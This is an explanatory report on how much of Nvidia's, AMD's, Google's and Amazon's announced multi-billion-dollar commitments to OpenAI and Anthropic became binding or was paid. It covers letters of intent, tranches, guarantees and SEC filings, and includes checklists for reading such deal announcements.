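# How much of AI-chip vendors' multi-billion-dollar commitments to AI labs is real cash

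## What chip vendors promise AI labs, and the stages between a promise and a payment

Since September 2025, companies that design AI chips have promised very large sums to the companies that build AI models on them. The chip vendors are mainly Nvidia, its rival AMD, and Google and Amazon, which also run cloud businesses. The buyers are AI labs, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. News reports tend to call these deals investments and give each a single number. That number may represent money the lab already has, money due in stages as data centers open, shares in the vendor, a debt the vendor pays only if somebody else fails to, or a non-binding plan.

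### Why vendors finance their own customers

A lab has to pay for computing well before the models it trains bring in any money. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2026 on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that land, power and building shells often have to be secured two or three years ahead. Lenders typically finance a data center when a creditworthy customer signs a long contract for its capacity, but the labs are young companies without that kind of credit. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, said on the call that the leading labs were outgrowing their "balance sheets and credit profiles".

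Nvidia, by contrast, has cash to spare. In the quarter to July 2026 it took in $96 billion of revenue and returned $26 billion to its shareholders, more than half of what it had put into AI labs in total. It has reason to invest in labs because its stakes may rise in value and the labs spend much of their money on chips. It also has a defensive motive, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing chips themselves, as Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya pointed out on the same call. OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at a campus in Ohio in exchange for Nvidia guaranteeing part of the campus's financing, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

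Critics call this circular financing because a supplier's money helps a customer buy that supplier's products, which makes sales look stronger than they would with independent demand alone. Kress raised the charge herself and rejected it, arguing that the labs have real and fast-growing demand and that Nvidia could redeploy the chips to other customers if a lab dropped out. She said the labs that Nvidia expects to support with its own balance sheet will bring in roughly a quarter of its business next year. The redeployment argument holds if one lab gets into trouble while others are still short of chips, but it is much weaker if demand falls everywhere, because Nvidia would lose the orders, the value of its stakes and the other customers at the same time.

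### What a gigawatt is, and what it costs

Announcements of these deals usually give their size in gigawatts, a measure of how much power a data center can draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The power supply limits how many chips a site can run, and it outlasts the chips. Kress said the Ohio site could go through several generations of Nvidia systems in 20 years. Two companies can therefore agree on gigawatts long before they know which chips they will install or what those chips will cost.

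Huang put the cost of a gigawatt of data center at about $60 billion, up from perhaps $30 billion five years earlier. Nvidia's own "revenue opportunity" is about $40 billion of that with Vera Rubin, the chip generation it began shipping in August 2026, compared with $25 billion for the previous generation, Blackwell, and $18 billion for Hopper before that. By this seller's estimate, Nvidia could receive about two thirds of the money spent on a new site if the customer buys its whole range of processors and networking gear. Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, has given a lower total of up to $47 billion per gigawatt, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. His figures of 3,557 server racks at roughly $9.1 million each come to about $32 billion, also around two thirds of the total.

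At Huang's prices, the 10 gigawatts in Nvidia's first big deal with OpenAI would cost $600 billion, of which Nvidia could receive $400 billion in sales. Nvidia's headline commitment of $100 billion would have covered a sixth of the cost, leaving $500 billion to come from other sources.

The yearly cost matters as much to a lab that rents. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site with Blackwell-generation servers, owned by a large US cloud company, costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. The estimate rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. The risk to a lender on such a project therefore depends partly on how long the chips last.

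### From announcement to cash

The first stage is an announcement, which on its own binds neither side. Dropping the plan would bring some embarrassment and perhaps a fall in the company's shares. The headline figure is normally the largest one on offer, and the "up to" in front of it is easily lost. *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) omits it from the title, but the article reports a pledge of up to $100 billion, which Nvidia would hand over progressively as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, and none of which had yet been transferred.

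Figures also leak while the parties are still negotiating. In July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly discussing a guarantee of as much as $250 billion for the Ohio campus. By August the figure was below $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, quoted in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), said the price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years roughly doubled in response to the July reports, from 40 to 82 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

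The parties may next sign a letter of intent, which states what they plan to agree. It can bind them on side matters such as confidentiality, but it normally leaves both free to withdraw without paying. The wording of news reports usually shows when a deal is at this stage. Fox Business' *Nvidia to invest up to $100B in OpenAI* noted that the two companies still aimed to finalize the details "in the coming weeks". The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) recounts that by February 2026 Huang was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment". A $30 billion stake took its place.

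A definitive agreement is the binding contract that fixes the amounts, conditions and remedies. A party that refuses to perform can expect a claim for damages, but it can leave without paying them if the contract provides an exit. Nscale, a young AI cloud (a company that buys AI chips and rents out the computing), is developing a data center for Anthropic. *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic can walk away if the project's funding misses a deadline. That funding may depend on Nvidia, which in October 2026 was discussing billions of dollars of credit guarantees for the project. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider's $45 Billion Anthropic Project* described the guarantee as "not yet signed". Different parties' promises to the same project can therefore be at different stages.

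Under most large agreements, the vendor doesn't have to pay until the other side meets certain conditions. If those conditions aren't met, the vendor can usually leave without penalty. A lab can also let the conditions fail by building more slowly, and it then forgoes the payment. Kress said in November 2026 that Nvidia's Ohio guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and purchase of computing equipment are under way, as Technopolis News reported three months after the deal became public. Once the conditions are met, refusing to pay is a breach of contract.

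The last stage is payment. The lab can now spend the money, and the investor can no longer withdraw, though it may be able to sell its shares. In August 2026, Kress put the amount at this stage at nearly $50 billion across the leading labs. A much larger figure, $118 billion, was circulating by November, but that was the most Nvidia might have to pay under its guarantees. Nvidia had paid nothing under them by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

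### Five promises under one name

A reader needs to know how far a deal has advanced, what the vendor would hand over at the end, and who would receive it.

The simplest of the five promises is to buy shares in the lab for cash. It is the only one that puts the vendor's money directly into the lab's account. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft said in November 2025 they would invest up to $10 billion and up to $5 billion, respectively, in Anthropic.

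A vendor can also give a lab warrants, which are rights to buy the vendor's own stock at a fixed price that can be as low as one cent a share. The lab earns these rights by meeting conditions such as buying chips. AMD gave OpenAI warrants of this kind in October 2025. The vendor pays no cash. Its existing shareholders bear the cost because each ends up owning a smaller percentage of the company, and the lab gets cash only when it sells the shares.

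A guarantee is a promise to cover someone else's obligation if they don't meet it. The beneficiary is usually a lender or a landlord, so the lab might receive no cash even if Nvidia had to pay a guarantee in full. The guarantee helps the lab get access to data centers, because builders can borrow, or borrow more cheaply, with a rich company behind them. Terms vary widely. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, for example, is capped at $105 billion and covers the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*).

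Vendors also agree to rent capacity back. Nvidia sells chips to an AI cloud and promises to pay for a minimum share of the resulting computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, which is known as take-or-pay. The promise reassures the cloud's lenders, and in return Nvidia takes a cut of the rental revenue above that minimum. "We get paid twice", Kress said, once for the hardware and again from the rent. Any cash Nvidia pays under these contracts goes to the cloud company. Such commitments can also be much larger than the equity investments. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* added up Nvidia's support for AI clouds and new data centers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, splits this into a little over $7 billion invested, or promised as investment, in the clouds themselves, and as much as $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, including promises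 to buy capacity.

In a purchase plan, the lab pays. As part of the November 2025 deal, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which is twice the most it could receive from its two new investors. Kress counts about 12 gigawatts of existing and planned OpenAI commitments to Nvidia systems. At $40 billion a gigawatt, that would mean up to $480 billion of sales, or less if some of the systems use older chips. Adding such a plan to the vendor's investment gives a large total for "the deal", but that total mixes money the lab would pay with money it would receive.

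In August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. This figure is separate from the five above because the money would come from others rather than from Nvidia. Most of it had not yet been raised.

The table sets out some of the main Nvidia and AMD deals by the promise behind each figure.

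| Date | Parties | Headline figure | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nvidia, OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | Investment, at the letter-of-intent stage |
| October 2025 | AMD, OpenAI | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Warrants |
| November 2025 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic | Up to $10 billion and up to $5 billion | Cash for shares |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Microsoft | $30 billion | Purchase plan: the lab pays |
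| Early 2026 | Nvidia, OpenAI | $30 billion | Cash for shares |
| August 2026 | Nvidia, OpenAI, developer SB Energy | Up to $105 billion | Guarantee |
| October 2026 | Nvidia, Nscale, for an Anthropic site | "Billions", on a $45 billion project | Guarantee, still in talks |

### Where to look in the accounts

Companies listed in the United States publish accounts every quarter in a filing called a 10-Q. A private lab doesn't have to publish accounts until it prepares to sell shares to the public and files a registration document called an S-1. Readers can check a headline against the relevant part of either filing.

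An income statement shows whether a company made a profit over a period. A vendor's chip sales appear there as revenue, and a rise in the value of its stake in a lab can appear as a gain even though the rise brought in no cash.

The balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a single day. A vendor usually lists its stake in a private lab under non-marketable equity securities (shares that do not trade on an exchange), at a carrying value that may differ from what the vendor paid.

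The cash-flow statement shows how much money moved because it records cash paid and received during the period. An investment that is still only a promise does not appear in it.

The commitments note to a company's financial statements covers what the company has promised to pay later or might have to pay if someone defaults. Much of the AI build-out appears there rather than under debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees at seven large technology companies. The Fed warned that these maximum amounts are "not directly comparable" with debt. Some of a vendor's commitments also have nothing to do with its customers. Arya added up the commitments and guarantees that Nvidia had disclosed by August 2026, got about $500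 billion, and asked whether that was the sum of its investments in the AI industry. Kress replied that the total included supply commitments, which pay for the parts Nvidia needs to build its own products. According to Gerut, supply and capacity commitments alone stood at $279 billion, more than half of Arya's figure.

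## Reading the announcement: Nvidia's $100 billion letter to OpenAI

A company's accounts come out weeks or months after it announces a deal. At first, readers usually have only a press release and sometimes a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Those documents often show whether anyone has promised to pay. For example, news outlets spent months repeating the $100 billion figure from the letter of intent that Nvidia and OpenAI signed in September 2025, but the letter never obliged Nvidia to pay OpenAI any of it.

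### What the companies announced

OpenAI (2025) and Nvidia (2025) published nearly identical texts on September 22, 2025, under a headline about a "strategic partnership to deploy 10 gigawatts" of Nvidia systems. Both texts open with three bullet points. The partnership "enables" OpenAI to build and deploy at least 10 gigawatts of data centers. Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in stages, as OpenAI brings each gigawatt into use. The first gigawatt "will be deployed" on Vera Rubin chips in the second half of 2026. The companies call the document a letter of intent only after these points.

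"Intends" describes a plan, which a company can change without breaking a promise. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so Nvidia could have invested $1 billion and still kept to the wording. OpenAI's deployment, by contrast, was set at "at least" 10 gigawatts. "Will" sounds firmest, but it refers to equipment that OpenAI would first have to order, finance and house.

Nvidia would also have paid OpenAI only for sites that opened. On the announced schedule, the first payment would have come with the first gigawatt, in the second half of 2026. If Nvidia had split the $100 billion evenly, it would have paid OpenAI $10 billion per gigawatt and sold about $40 billion of equipment for each gigawatt, at the price Huang later gave for Vera Rubin.

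### Legal form and filings

The legal form of a deal matters more than any single verb. "Memorandum of understanding", "framework" and "term sheet" usually describe the same stage as "letter of intent". A plain statement that the companies "have entered into an agreement" usually means the agreement is definitive. "Partnership" has no fixed legal meaning in a press release and can describe either stage.

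A second check is whether the company has filed a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies use to report important events. Under Item 1.01, a company generally has four business days to report a material definitive agreement made outside the ordinary course of business. A non-binding letter of intent doesn't trigger this duty, so an Item 1.01 filing is strong evidence of a binding contract. The company may also attach the contract itself.

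The absence of such a filing is weaker evidence, because a company as large as Nvidia can decide that a multibillion-dollar deal is not material to it, or that a supply contract is part of its ordinary business. Companies can also voluntarily include a press release in an 8-K, usually under Item 7.01 or 8.01, without giving the release any more legal force. The item number therefore matters when judging whether an 8-K confirms a deal.

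### November 2025: an "opportunity to invest"

Nvidia had to describe the letter more carefully in its next quarterly report. In the commitments note to its *Form 10-Q* (2025), for the quarter to October 26, Nvidia put its investment commitments at $6.5 billion, including $5 billion for shares in the chipmaker Intel. In the next sentence, it describes the OpenAI deal as "a letter of intent with an opportunity to invest", without giving a dollar amount or including it in the total. Nvidia then reports that it "entered into an agreement" in November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, subject to closing conditions.

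Nvidia used different language for three deals that many news reports would have called investments. It said it had committed to invest in Intel, pending a regulator's approval, and had signed a contract to invest in Anthropic, subject to conditions. It described the OpenAI deal as an opportunity to invest.

The same filing shows that Nvidia held $60.6 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell, too little to pay $100 billion at once. Its operations had brought in $66.5 billion in the previous nine months, so it could have paid over several years. But Nvidia warned that its available funds might limit what it could invest in partners.

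That warning comes from the risk factors, the section of a filing where a company lists what could go wrong for shareholders. The annual report has the full list, but a quarterly report needs only the material changes, so a new passage shows what the company and its lawyers think has changed. Nvidia wrote of OpenAI, "There is no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements".

The phrase "no assurance" is a poor guide on its own. Companies use it partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, and Nvidia also applied it to the completion of "any investment", which would include the one it had already agreed with Anthropic. The two deals differ in what Nvidia declined to assure, since the Anthropic agreement existed but might not close on the expected terms, while Nvidia had no agreement yet with OpenAI.

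In another risk factor relevant to the 10 gigawatts, Nvidia cautioned that when governments and companies announce plans to buy its products, the announcements "are often non-binding and may not result in committed volumes". It did not name OpenAI there, but the description fits. OpenAI's purchases under the letter were no more certain than Nvidia's investment.

### December 2025: no contract, and no place in the order book

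On December 2, an interviewer at a UBS technology conference in Arizona asked Kress how much of the 10 gigawatts was locked in. "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement", she replied. Fortune (2025) reported this as an admission that the deal "isn't actually final", but Nvidia had already disclosed it in its 10-Q two weeks earlier.

Nvidia had been telling investors that it had $500 billion of bookings for Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2026. Kress also said that day that this total did not include anything from the agreement Nvidia was still negotiating with OpenAI, according to Deep News' *NVIDIA CFO Clarifies $500 Billion Chip Orders Exclude OpenAI Deal* (2025). This was more useful to investors than her other statement, because it meant Nvidia would not have to lower the figure if the talks failed.

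The exclusion covered the new agreement but not necessarily everything OpenAI was already using. Nvidia had disclosed in its 10-Q that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" renting computing from Nvidia's cloud customers. The $500 billion could include orders from those clouds that ultimately served OpenAI.

By coincidence, analysts' highest estimates of Nvidia's revenue from the OpenAI deal had reached a similar figure, about $500 billion, according to an automated news summary by AllMind. The source is weak, but the estimate is plausible, since Huang's later prices imply $400 billion for 10 gigawatts. $500 billion would be more than twice Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, $216 billion. An investor who confused the two figures could have concluded that the order book already included the OpenAI deal, when Kress had just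 said it did not.

### February 2026: "never a commitment"

At the end of January, Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia would join OpenAI's next funding round and "invest a great deal of money", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026). He didn't give a figure, but he called the amount "huge" and said it might be Nvidia's largest investment ever.

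The next day, a reporter asked Huang about the $100 billion. "It was never a commitment", he said, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says* (2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount, and Nvidia would go "one step at a time". Huang was right that Nvidia had no legal commitment, but his account differs from what the companies said in September, which was that Nvidia *intended* to invest. Calling it an invitation leaves open whether Nvidia ever planned to invest the full amount.

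Over the following weeks, the reported size of the new investment rose by half. On February 3, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Nears Deal to Invest $20 Billion in OpenAI Round* (2026) put it at $20 billion, citing unnamed people close to the talks, and warned that the terms could change. By February 20 the figure was $30 billion, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). Five days later Nvidia disclosed that it was "finalizing an investment and partnership agreement with OpenAI", but again gave no assurance that the deal would go through.

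The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) quotes that disclosure alongside a deal Nvidia had already closed. In December, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a smaller chip designer, for $13 billion "paid at closing" and another $4 billion due within a year. Nvidia could give exact amounts and dates for Groq because it had a contract and had paid most of the price.

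Nvidia's descriptions of its deals over these five months run roughly from weakest to strongest as follows.

| Nvidia's wording | Deal | What it meant for cash |
|---|---|---|
| "an opportunity to invest" | OpenAI, November 2025 | Nothing owed |
| "intends to invest up to $100 billion" | OpenAI, September 2025 | Nothing owed, but a stated plan |
| "finalizing" an agreement | OpenAI, February 2026 | Nothing owed yet, contract close |
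| "entered into an agreement", "subject to certain closing conditions" | Anthropic, November 2025 | Owed if the conditions are met |
| "committed to invest $5 billion" | Intel, autumn 2025 | Owed if the regulator approves |
| "paid at closing" | Groq, December 2025 | $13 billion gone from Nvidia's account |

Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to how much investors cared about the OpenAI deal. The September announcement set off a rally, according to Deep News. But on the morning of February 26, the day after Nvidia said an OpenAI agreement was close, its shares were down about 5%, even though its sales and forecast had both beaten expectations. Briefing.com's market note, *NVIDIA Powers Up* (2026), attributed the drop to investors questioning whether such growth could last after very large gains. The results and the OpenAI news came out together, so their effects on the share price can't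 be separated.

### What became of the $100 billion

OpenAI later raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation, in a round that SoftBank and Amazon co-led, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Invests $30bn in $122bn OpenAI Funding Round*. Nvidia pledged $30 billion, about a quarter of the total. If the valuation includes the new money, that would buy roughly 3.5% of OpenAI.

This $30 billion stake may have replaced the letter or come on top of it. eWeek reported that the companies had abandoned their unfinished $100 billion framework for a simpler purchase of shares. But Huang's "one step at a time" could also mean that the stake was a first step and Nvidia might invest more later.

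Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April 26 lists $27 billion in outstanding investment commitments to all companies combined. The total would have been far higher if Nvidia had still owed OpenAI the other $70 billion. The two companies may have still hoped for further investment, but the letter left Nvidia with no obligation to make it.

OpenAI's plan to use Nvidia's chips seems to have survived intact, even though Nvidia's planned investment shrank by 70%. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* describes the stake as paired with multi-year computing commitments. Kress's August count of about 12 gigawatts for OpenAI is higher than the letter's 10 gigawatts, but the two figures may not cover the same things.

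### How much of the $30 billion Nvidia has paid

eWeek wrote of "a $30 billion check", which suggests a single payment. Nvidia's figures point to instalments instead. On February 25 it was still finalizing the agreement, so any payment must have come later. In the whole quarter to April 26 it spent $18.6 billion on stakes in private companies and infrastructure funds of every kind. Even if all of that had gone to OpenAI, Nvidia would still have had $11.4 billion left to pay.

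A single payment after April doesn't fit either, because Nvidia would then have had at least $30 billion of commitments outstanding on April 26, and it reported $27 billion. If the agreement was in force by that date and Nvidia counted all of the unpaid part, OpenAI had received between $3 billion and $18.6 billion. Nvidia expected to pay the rest of its commitments by the end of its financial year in January 2027, "subject to certain contingencies".

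Nvidia had probably paid OpenAI most of the $30 billion by August, and perhaps all of it. The best evidence is the total of nearly $50 billion that Kress gave that month for Nvidia's funded investments in the leading labs. Nvidia's November 2025 agreement with Anthropic accounts for at most $10 billion of that total. If OpenAI had received only half of its $30 billion, the other labs, including Anthropic, would have had to receive about $35 billion. Because this estimate is inferred from a combined total, it is less certain than the April range.

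### Did the letter mislead investors?

The companies have a good defense, because their announcement used the words "letter of intent", "intends" and "up to". Nvidia told shareholders in its next quarterly report that it had no definitive agreement, and Kress repeated this when asked. Nvidia also left the deal out of the bookings figure it gave investors, as a company would if it regarded the deal as uncertain. Much of the confusion came from the press. On the day of the announcement, Lichtenberg called the plan a pledge, though the same article mentioned the letter of intent. By December, Deep News was describing the letter as "committing" to deploy 10 gigawatts. Wu and Lichtenberg (2026) still used "pledge" in the headline *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'*, which reported Huang's denial that there had been one.

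The companies can be faulted for what they emphasized. They put 10 gigawatts in the headline and $100 billion in the bullet points, and left the deal's legal status for the text below. They wrote that the first gigawatt "will be deployed" when they had no contract for it. Huang promoted the deal in superlatives. Nvidia's clearest early warning came two months later, in the risk factors of a quarterly filing that far fewer people read than the coverage of the announcement. In the meantime, investors had bid up shares and some analysts had apparently begun to estimate the revenue.

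The announcement accurately described what had been signed, and a careful reader could have seen within a minute that it was non-binding. But it was misleading about how likely the full amount was. "Up to $100 billion" leads readers to expect something near $100 billion, and the companies should have known that. They could have prevented most of the confusion by putting "non-binding" in the first bullet point. Investors who relied on the headline still made an avoidable mistake, and they could easily repeat it because companies still announce deals this way.

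### Questions for a new announcement

- What do the companies call the document? The answer may be below the headline and the bullet points.
- Has the vendor agreed to pay, or does it intend, plan or expect to?
- Is there a minimum payment as well as a maximum?
- What has to happen before the first payment, and which company controls whether it happens?
- Has either company filed an 8-K under Item 1.01?
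- In the vendor's next 10-Q, is the amount part of its investment commitments, or does it only mention the deal next to them?
- Do the risk factors concern the completion of an agreement, or whether there will be one at all?
- Has the vendor included the resulting sales in its bookings or forecasts?
- If a smaller deal follows, does the vendor still list any obligation from the first one?

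## Reading the payment conditions: tranches, milestones and "up to"

A binding contract can also be for "up to" some amount. Unlike Nvidia five months earlier, Amazon signed a definitive agreement in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. But it owed only $15 billion by the end of March, and would owe the other $35 billion only if certain conditions were met before the end of 2028.

In a deal like this, the investor buys some shares soon after signing and agrees to buy more in later instalments, or tranches. The investor has less to lose if the lab fails early, and the lab has been promised money for data centers it hasn't built yet.

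Each later tranche has a trigger, the event that starts the purchase, such as the lab reaching a revenue target. The contract also lists closing conditions, which must hold on the day of payment, so a trigger can occur without any payment following. In Amazon's contract, for example, OpenAI's statements about its own business must still be accurate, regulators must have given any required approval, and OpenAI must not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself.

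An investor can usually waive a condition that exists for its own protection. If a lab narrowly misses a target, an investor that still wants the shares can buy them anyway.

### Who controls the trigger

Some tranches depend only on the investor's choice, so the lab can't count on the money. In April 2026, for example, Amazon obtained an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future funding rounds. Such an option adds to the headline figure but doesn't oblige the investor to pay.

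Other triggers depend on the lab opening data centers, reaching a level of revenue or simply asking for the money. The lab fully controls only the request, because its revenue depends on customers and its data centers depend on deliveries of chips and power. Under the September 2025 letter, the gigawatts of data-center capacity that would have triggered Nvidia's payments required Nvidia's own chips. Under such terms, a vendor that delivers late can postpone its own investment.

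The remaining triggers are outside events such as a stock-market listing, a regulator's approval or a later funding round with other investors. A lab can file for a listing, but completing it depends on public investors buying the shares. AMD's warrants for OpenAI also have conditions tied to AMD's share price, which neither company controls.

Many tranches depend on two or three of these conditions at once, so a reader can't learn much from a phrase like "subject to milestones" without knowing whose milestones they are.

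### Nvidia and Microsoft in Anthropic

The November 2025 agreements have the least public detail. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, with no stated minimum, first payment or schedule. The only condition Nvidia published was "certain closing conditions", in its 10-Q that month.

It is not clear how much either company has paid. Kress's August 2026 total for Nvidia's stakes in the leading labs could include the full $10 billion, but it doesn't show that Anthropic received it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Nvidia had not named Anthropic in any filing in 2026.

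Much more is known about the money going the other way. Anthropic initially promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from the amended S-1 that Anthropic must now buy at least $44.9 billion from Microsoft, $121.3 billion from Google and $110 billion from Amazon. It owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver it.

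Microsoft's promise to Anthropic therefore has a ceiling of $5 billion, while Anthropic's promise to Microsoft has a floor of $44.9 billion.

### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

Amazon's OpenAI deal is the best documented of these investments because Amazon published most of the contract. Amazon announced that it "will invest $50 billion", starting with $15 billion, with the rest to follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* describes the investment as "up to" $50 billion, a qualifier Amazon's announcement omitted.

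The deal in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, passes the test for being binding because Amazon disclosed the $35 billion commitment under Item 1.01 and attached the contract. The $15 billion was due on March 31, subject to closing conditions. Amazon's quarterly report for the period ending that day confirms that it paid on time (Amazon, 2026).

The contract for the rest, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), has three triggers:

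- Before OpenAI lists its shares, Amazon can buy some or all of the remaining shares whenever it chooses.
- If OpenAI reaches a "Mandatory Funding Event", Amazon must buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving notice of it.
- If OpenAI plans a stock-market listing in the United States, Amazon must also buy all of them. The purchase falls due four weeks after OpenAI gives notice, or five business days after it publicly files its S-1, whichever is later.

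OpenAI must give notice of a listing at least six weeks before it expects to list. If every other condition holds, it should therefore receive Amazon's money before its shares start trading. Amazon's shorter summary in the 8-K gives the impression that the payment follows the listing.

Amazon blacked out the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event, which the SEC allows for details a company considers immaterial and confidential. It also withheld two closing conditions, one about "Specified Events" and one about the companies' commercial agreements. Outsiders therefore know that milestones exist, but not what they are, how hard they are to meet or whether OpenAI is close to meeting them.

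The commitment ends on December 31, 2028, nearly three years after an announcement that referred to "the coming months". It ends earlier if either company validly terminates their collaboration agreement, under which Amazon offers services built on OpenAI's models. Amazon would then no longer have to buy the remaining shares, and OpenAI could lose up to $35 billion of investment.

The obligation is strong while it lasts, though. The buyer is an Amazon subsidiary, and Amazon guarantees the payment. If the conditions are met and Amazon refuses to pay, OpenAI can ask a Delaware court to order the purchase rather than award damages.

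By the end of March 2026, Amazon had paid $15 billion and still reported the $35 billion as a commitment. It is unclear whether Amazon has bought any of the remaining shares since then.

### Google and Amazon in Anthropic

Anthropic's two largest cloud suppliers both promised it more money in the same week of April 2026. Google's deal was worth up to $40 billion. Anthropic said Google was committing $10 billion in cash immediately and would invest another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets (Bloomberg, *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic*, 2026).

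The exhibits to Anthropic's S-1 gave more detail. Rijo (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google "can tie" the $30 billion to revenue targets. This wording suggests that the targets protect Google and that it may choose whether to insist on them. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the S-1 also describes a $10 billion option for Google to buy shares. The option may be part of the $30 billion or come on top of it.

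Anthropic has plausibly reached some revenue targets, given its growth. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Whether it has depends on where Google and Anthropic set the targets, and it is not established that Google has paid any of the $30 billion.

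Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, on top of the $8 billion it had invested since 2023. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing CNBC, describes the $20 billion as "tied to commercial milestones". A reader would probably think this means Anthropic had to reach sales targets.

Amazon describes the $20 billion differently in its quarterly report. It is a facility, similar to a credit line except that Anthropic gives Amazon shares or convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) in return for the cash. None of the money was available at the start. Parts become available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing capacity to Anthropic, and Anthropic then decides whether to draw the money. If Anthropic never asks for it, Amazon can keep its commitment without paying anything.

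According to Rijo, the S-1 exhibits also cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12%, and that cap could block a purchase even after Amazon has delivered the capacity.

By the end of June, Amazon had paid more than the first $5 billion. It bought $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. With the earlier $8 billion, that makes $18 billion, the same total EconoTimes reports.

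The second $5 billion probably came from Amazon's option to join future funding rounds. Anthropic raised money from investors in May, the sum matches the option exactly, and a draw on the facility before a listing would have produced convertible notes instead of preferred stock. Every dollar Amazon invests through the option reduces the $20 billion facility by a dollar, so the facility has probably shrunk to $15 billion. Adding the option to the original $20 billion would count the same $5 billion twice.

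Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. The facility expires 30 months after a listing, so Anthropic has until about May 2029 to use it. Anything it draws from now on will be in exchange for ordinary shares.

The table sets out the terms and what is known about payment.

| Investor and lab | Due at or soon after signing | Conditional sum | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Anthropic | No amount published | Up to $10 billion | Closing conditions, not described | Amount paid not established |
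| Microsoft, Anthropic | No amount published | Up to $5 billion | No details published | Amount paid not established |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $15 billion | $35 billion | Amazon's choice, confidential milestones or a listing | $15 billion paid; $35 billion outstanding in March 2026 |
| Google, Anthropic | $10 billion | $30 billion | Revenue targets | Payment of the $30 billion not established |
| Amazon, Anthropic | $5 billion | Up to $20 billion | Amazon delivers capacity and Anthropic draws, or Amazon uses its $5 billion option | $10 billion paid by June 2026 |

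None of the investors is known to have formally dropped or waived a condition.

### Did Nvidia buy shares in Anthropic's listing?

In September 2026, Nvidia was considering investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), according to one unnamed source cited in CNA's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic's mega IPO* (2026). The IPO went ahead in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nvidia's participation is unconfirmed, so the $10 billion shouldn't count towards what it has invested or promised.

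Nvidia's latest accounts can't show whether it bought any of the shares, because they end on October 25, more than three weeks before the shares were sold. The accounts for the period to January 2027 may show a purchase, though perhaps without Anthropic's name.

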